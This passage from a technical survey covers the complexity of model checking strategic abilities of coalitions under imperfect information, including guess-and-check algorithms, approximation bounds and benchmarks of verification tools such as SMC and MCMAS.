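The same argument cannot work for formulas with common knowledge, because the consensus theorem shows that strings of every length can matter. Decidability for these formulas is open. Adding "until" as well would make the problem undecidable, by van der Meyden and Shilov's result on perfect recall.

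The language also has no operator for ability, so it can describe what agents know while they follow given strategies but cannot express that a coalition has a strategy. Its strategies do not have to be uniform. In the 2026 version of their article, Sierra Miranda and Studer name an extension to Strategy Logic as future work. *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* identifies a problem that such an extension will have to solve. In the full Strategy Logic, agents can change strategies during a play. A partner who knows an agent's strategy might then know only the current one and believe that the agent has followed it from the start, or she might know the whole sequence. She could learn different things from the same action in the two cases.

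## 2004 to 2026: the cost of checking strategies without memory

An agent with perfect recall can face infinitely many histories, so no algorithm can try all her strategies. A memoryless strategy is a table with one action for each observation, and a finite game allows only finitely many such tables. An algorithm can therefore decide what a coalition can enforce by checking them all, even if the members see different things. This also works if each member has a fixed number of memory values. Vester showed that it does not work if members may use any finite number.

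The usual method goes back to Schobbens's 2004 article. To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ:

1. Guess a uniform memoryless strategy for each member of A.
2. Delete every move that these strategies exclude.
3. Check that φ is true on every play that remains.

The deletions leave a transition graph with no coalition to reason about, so step 3 is ordinary temporal model checking. In the shell game, g2 has a real choice only in q_L and q_R, and he must choose the same shell in both, so there are only two strategies to try for ⟨⟨g2⟩⟩◇win.

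| g2's strategy | Moves left in q_L and q_R | States from which every play reaches q_win |
|---|---|---|
| pick left | q_L to q_win, q_R to q_lose | q_L, q_win |
| pick right | q_L to q_lose, q_R to q_win | q_R, q_win |

Under objective ability, g2 can win from any state that appears in at least one row, namely q_L, q_R and q_win. Under subjective ability, a single row must contain the current state and every state that looks the same to him, so he can win only from q_win.

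For a coalition, the kind of group knowledge matters only at this last step, where it determines the states from which one joint strategy has to win.

### Games listed state by state

Suppose first that the input lists every state and transition. A strategy is then no longer than the game's description, and steps 2 and 3 take polynomial time for ATL. So checking a formula with one strategic operator and no negation in front of it is in NP. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga (2014) report in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems* that this problem is NP-complete. With perfect information, the same check takes polynomial time because a coalition that sees the state can build its strategy one step at a time.

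Formulas with nested or negated operators need more than one guess. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○¬⟨⟨g2⟩⟩◇win means that after the next move, g2 will be unable to win. The algorithm uses an NP solver to check in each state whether the inner ability holds, records the answers as a new basic fact, and then evaluates the outer operators. At q_0 the formula is true under subjective ability and false under objective ability. The algorithm calls the solver polynomially many times, so the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ, and Jamroga and Dix showed in 2006 that it is Δ₂ᵖ-complete.

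For ATL* the problem is PSPACE-complete. Step 3 has to check an arbitrary temporal formula on all plays, which is PSPACE-hard even for the empty coalition, when there is no strategy to guess. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) gives this argument for games in which everyone sees the state, and it also holds for uniform strategies. The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can try the strategies one at a time, reusing the same polynomial memory.

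### One step and a poorly informed member

An algorithm can check objective ability for one-step goals in polynomial time. Uniformity makes no difference to a single step from a given state, so the algorithm only has to try the coalition's joint actions there.

The complexity of checking subjective one-step ability lies between NP and Δ₂ᵖ, because under general knowledge one decision can turn into many. Suppose coalition members b and c each see the name of a town, and the two towns are either the same or joined by a road. Then b and c each name one of three colours. They succeed if they name the same colour when the towns are the same and different colours when the towns are joined. A third member, a, sees neither name and can only wait.

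The coalition {a, b, c} must succeed from every state that some member considers possible. Since a considers every pair of towns possible, b and c need a strategy that correctly colours the whole map with three colours. Deciding whether a map of towns and roads has such a colouring is a standard NP-complete problem.

Without a, general knowledge is a much weaker requirement for the pair. They have to cover only the states in which b sees his actual town or c sees hers, and they can always do so. This is consistent with a result of Bulling and Jamroga, cited in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016), that one-step abilities of coalitions with at most two members can be checked in polynomial time. If the pair needs common knowledge of its strategy, the problem is hard even without a, because chains of roads link all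 the towns of a connected map.

Distributed knowledge avoids the difficulty for coalitions of any size. Each member has the same observation in all the states that no member can tell apart from the actual one, and so takes the same action in each of them. The coalition needs a single joint action, as in the objective case, but that action has to work in all these states.

### Games described by variables

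Verification tools usually take as input a description of the game rather than a list of its states. The description consists of yes-or-no variables and Boolean formulas for what each agent observes, which actions it may take and what those actions bring about. Thirty variables can describe more than a billion states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the complexity of checking as a function of the length of such a description.

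P^NEXP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by consulting a solver for NEXPTIME problems. AEXP(poly) is the class of problems solvable in exponential time when two opposing players take polynomially many turns guessing. AEXP(poly) contains P^NEXP and is contained in EXPSPACE. All the bounds in the table are for memoryless uniform strategies, and all but one are exact.

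| Logic | States listed, objective | States listed, subjective | Variables, objective | Variables, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step ability | P | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | PSPACE | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |

Model checking for Epistemic Strategy Logic, which has operators for individual, distributed and common knowledge, is PSPACE-complete when the states are listed explicitly and AEXP(poly)-complete when they are described by variables. The logic's formulas can alternate between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy", and each alternation adds a round of guessing to the check. The lower bound holds without the knowledge operators, so they do not raise the complexity.

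In 2015 Huang, Chen and Su claimed that checking ATL and ATL* is NEXPTIME-complete for games described by variables, but He and colleagues found errors in the proofs of both the lower and upper bounds. The formula used for the lower bound expresses an objective one-step ability, which is only PSPACE-complete to check. The algorithm for the upper bound uses polynomially many alternations, so it shows only that the problem is in AEXP(poly), not that it is in NEXPTIME.

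The corrected upper bound again uses guess-and-check. The algorithm writes out the whole game in exponential time. Then, for each strategic operator, starting with the innermost, it checks in every state whether a suitable uniform strategy exists. ATL* is no harder to check than ATL here, because turning a temporal goal into an automaton takes exponential time, as does writing out the states.

For the lower bound, He and colleagues start from a logical formula over bits x₁, …, x_w that has at least one solution. The task is to find the last bit of the solution whose bits form the largest binary number. One can find the bits in order, since x_i is 1 exactly when some solution agrees with the bits already found and has x_i = 1. The formula also contains unknown Boolean functions, whose truth tables can be exponentially long. In the game, one agent stands for each function and sees only that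 function's arguments, so the agent's uniform strategy is the function's truth table.

The game has a stage for each bit. At stage i the coalition claims values for the earlier bits, sets x_i to 1 and chooses the later bits. An opponent then either tests the logical formula, which leads to a state marked yes if it comes out true, or challenges an earlier claim about some x_j. If the claim was 1, play goes to stage j, where the coalition must win again. If it was 0, play first passes through a state marked neg. The ATL formulas are φ₀ = ⊤ and

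φ_{k+1} = ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(¬neg U (yes ∨ (neg ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○¬φ_k)))

After a claim of 0, the coalition must therefore be unable to win from stage j. Guessing one winning strategy is enough to show that a bit is 1, but showing that a bit is 0 requires ruling out every strategy. So one NEXPTIME question is not enough, and later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. The coalition can win from stage w exactly when the last bit of the largest solution is 1.

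### Why subjective one-step ability becomes so expensive

When a game is described with variables, an objective one-step ability still depends on a single joint action, which takes few bits to write down. An algorithm can try every joint action and evaluate inner abilities with polynomial memory. Under subjective ability, the members may need to choose actions for exponentially many states.

The proof for this case uses the same device as the towns example. Opponents choose values for some variables y. Some coalition members see none of these values, while each agent who stands for a function sees the values of its arguments. If the strategy had to work only in the actual state, that agent would supply a single bit. But his partners consider every value of y possible, so he has to supply a whole truth table that works for all of these values. A one-step ability then expresses that there are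 functions that work for every y, and whether such functions exist is a NEXPTIME question.

General and common knowledge coincide in the states that this proof uses, so the problem is equally hard for both. With distributed knowledge, the problem would stay in PSPACE by the argument given for the towns. The jump in complexity therefore comes from requiring that even the worst-informed members know a winning action without hearing from the others, rather than from the knowledge requirement alone.

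### How tools search for strategies

Pilecki and colleagues implemented guess-and-check in SMC, a program that handles formulas with one strategic operator under objective ability. SMC starts with no choices fixed and adds an action only when play can reach a state that needs one, so strategies that differ only in unreachable states count as one.

They tested it on a game in which workers attack or defend three castles. Each worker sees which castles have fallen and whether he can defend his own. With three workers, a coalition of two has about 430 million strategies, but only 283 differ where it matters. The table compares SMC with an experimental version of MCMAS, a widely used model checker.

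| Workers | Goal of two workers | SMC | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | defeat the third castle (possible) | 0.1 s | 72 s |
| 3 | defeat all castles (impossible) | 5.4 s | 78 s |
| 4 | defeat the third castle (possible) | 0.2 s | stopped after two hours |

SMC needed only one attempt for each achievable goal but had to try all 283 strategies for the impossible one. The comparison with MCMAS isn't quite fair, because MCMAS checks subjective ability with general knowledge. Pilecki and colleagues estimate that MCMAS therefore has 162 times as many paths to check with three workers and 324 times as many with four.

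With seven workers, five of them in the coalition, there are about 4 × 10²¹ strategies. A variant of SMC that fixes choices along only one path found a winning strategy in just over four minutes, though it can miss strategies. The complete search ran out of time. The standard version of MCMAS, which lets agents see everything, took two seconds.

### Bounds in place of exact answers

A tool can also avoid the search by computing two simpler conditions, one necessary for an ability and one sufficient. The necessary condition, or upper bound, used by Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski is that every member knows the coalition could succeed if it saw the state. If this condition fails, the coalition lacks the ability.

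The lower bound is harder to find. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) reports that the obvious method, applying ATL's step-by-step computation to uniform strategies, was much faster but gave results that showed no correlation with the correct ones. For coalitions, one cause is general knowledge, under which the states that one step of the plan must cover can overlap with those of another step. The two steps may then prescribe different actions for the same states.

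Jamroga and colleagues solve this by requiring each step to work from every state linked to the current one by common knowledge. Two such sets of states are either identical or disjoint, so the pieces always fit together. For the goal ◇φ, the lower bound is the smallest solution of

Z ↔ E_Aφ ∨ ⟨A⟩•Z

Here ⟨A⟩•Z means that A has one uniform strategy that leads into Z from every linked state and stays among the linked states until then. The strategy may take several moves to reach Z, which helps agents who don't notice every move.

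The answer is exact if the bounds agree and inconclusive otherwise. In the shell game they disagree at q_L. The upper bound is true there because g2 knows that he could win if he saw the ball, but the lower bound is false because no single pick wins from both q_L and q_R. For single agents, computing both bounds takes polynomial time. For coalitions, the time depends on how many states common knowledge links together, so the method suits coalitions whose members see similar things.

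The main test was the last few tricks of a bridge hand, in which one player looks for a winning line without seeing the opponents' cards. The bounds agreed in every instance.

| States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact check with MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 2.4 hours |
| 12,626 | 0.16 s | 0.05 s | none within 48 hours |
| 534,722 | 172 s | 2.6 s | none within 48 hours |
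| 2,443,467 | 76 hours | 32 minutes | none within 48 hours |

The times in the last row and for the exact check on 310 states each come from a single hand, and the other times are averages over 20 hands. Jamroga and colleagues report that the bounds diverge for decks of more than 20 cards. When they made the player absent-minded, so that she saw the cards on the table only at the end of each trick, the bounds agreed in 90% of the smaller hands and 80% of the larger ones.

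The method does not help with the castles game because the game's states do not record the workers' own earlier moves. Memoryless workers therefore consider possible some states that their strategy could never have reached. Even one step before winning, they may have no strategy that wins from every state they consider possible. Jamroga and colleagues reply that a realistic model would let agents remember what they did a few steps ago.

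Later tools combine these ideas. *STV+Reductions* (2023) can shrink the game before computing the bounds or searching directly for a strategy. *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) checks parts of a system separately under assumptions about the rest. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) uses the same pair of bounds for formulas with more than two truth values, and the bounds matched in all its experiments. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* starts from some strategy and repeatedly improves it.

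### Games in which the available actions change

In all these games, the actions are fixed in advance. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators for evaluating a formula after granting or removing actions. Each update specifies the action, the agents who gain or lose it, a condition that picks out the affected states, and any other agents to inform. Because agents always know which actions they have, those who receive the action learn whether the condition holds.

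In their example, two robots are carrying an oxygen tank to a man called Bob. The robots are in the salon and would reach his room by moving right together. From the balcony they would have to move left. Robot 1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony, robot 2 cannot tell the salon from Bob's room, and robot 2 cannot yet move right.

| Where robot 2 gains "right" | What robot 1 considers possible | What robot 2 considers possible | Can they reach Bob in one step? |
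|---|---|---|---|
| everywhere | salon, balcony | salon, Bob's room | no |
| everywhere except Bob's room | salon, balcony | salon | no |
| only in the salon, and robot 1 is told | salon | salon | yes |

These verdicts assume subjective ability. The article's printed truth clause requires success only from the actual state, so under that clause the first update would be enough.

Model checking remains Δ₂ᵖ-complete. The algorithm records which actions and uncertainties remain after each update, then guesses strategies from the remaining actions. Under perfect information, deciding whether some update of limited size makes a formula true is NP-complete. The corresponding question under imperfect information is open.

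The robots could also do without the extra information if they pooled what they know. Robot 1 can rule out Bob's room and robot 2 can rule out the balcony, so after the first update they have distributed knowledge that moving right will work. Galimullin and colleagues leave operators for distributed and common knowledge to future work.
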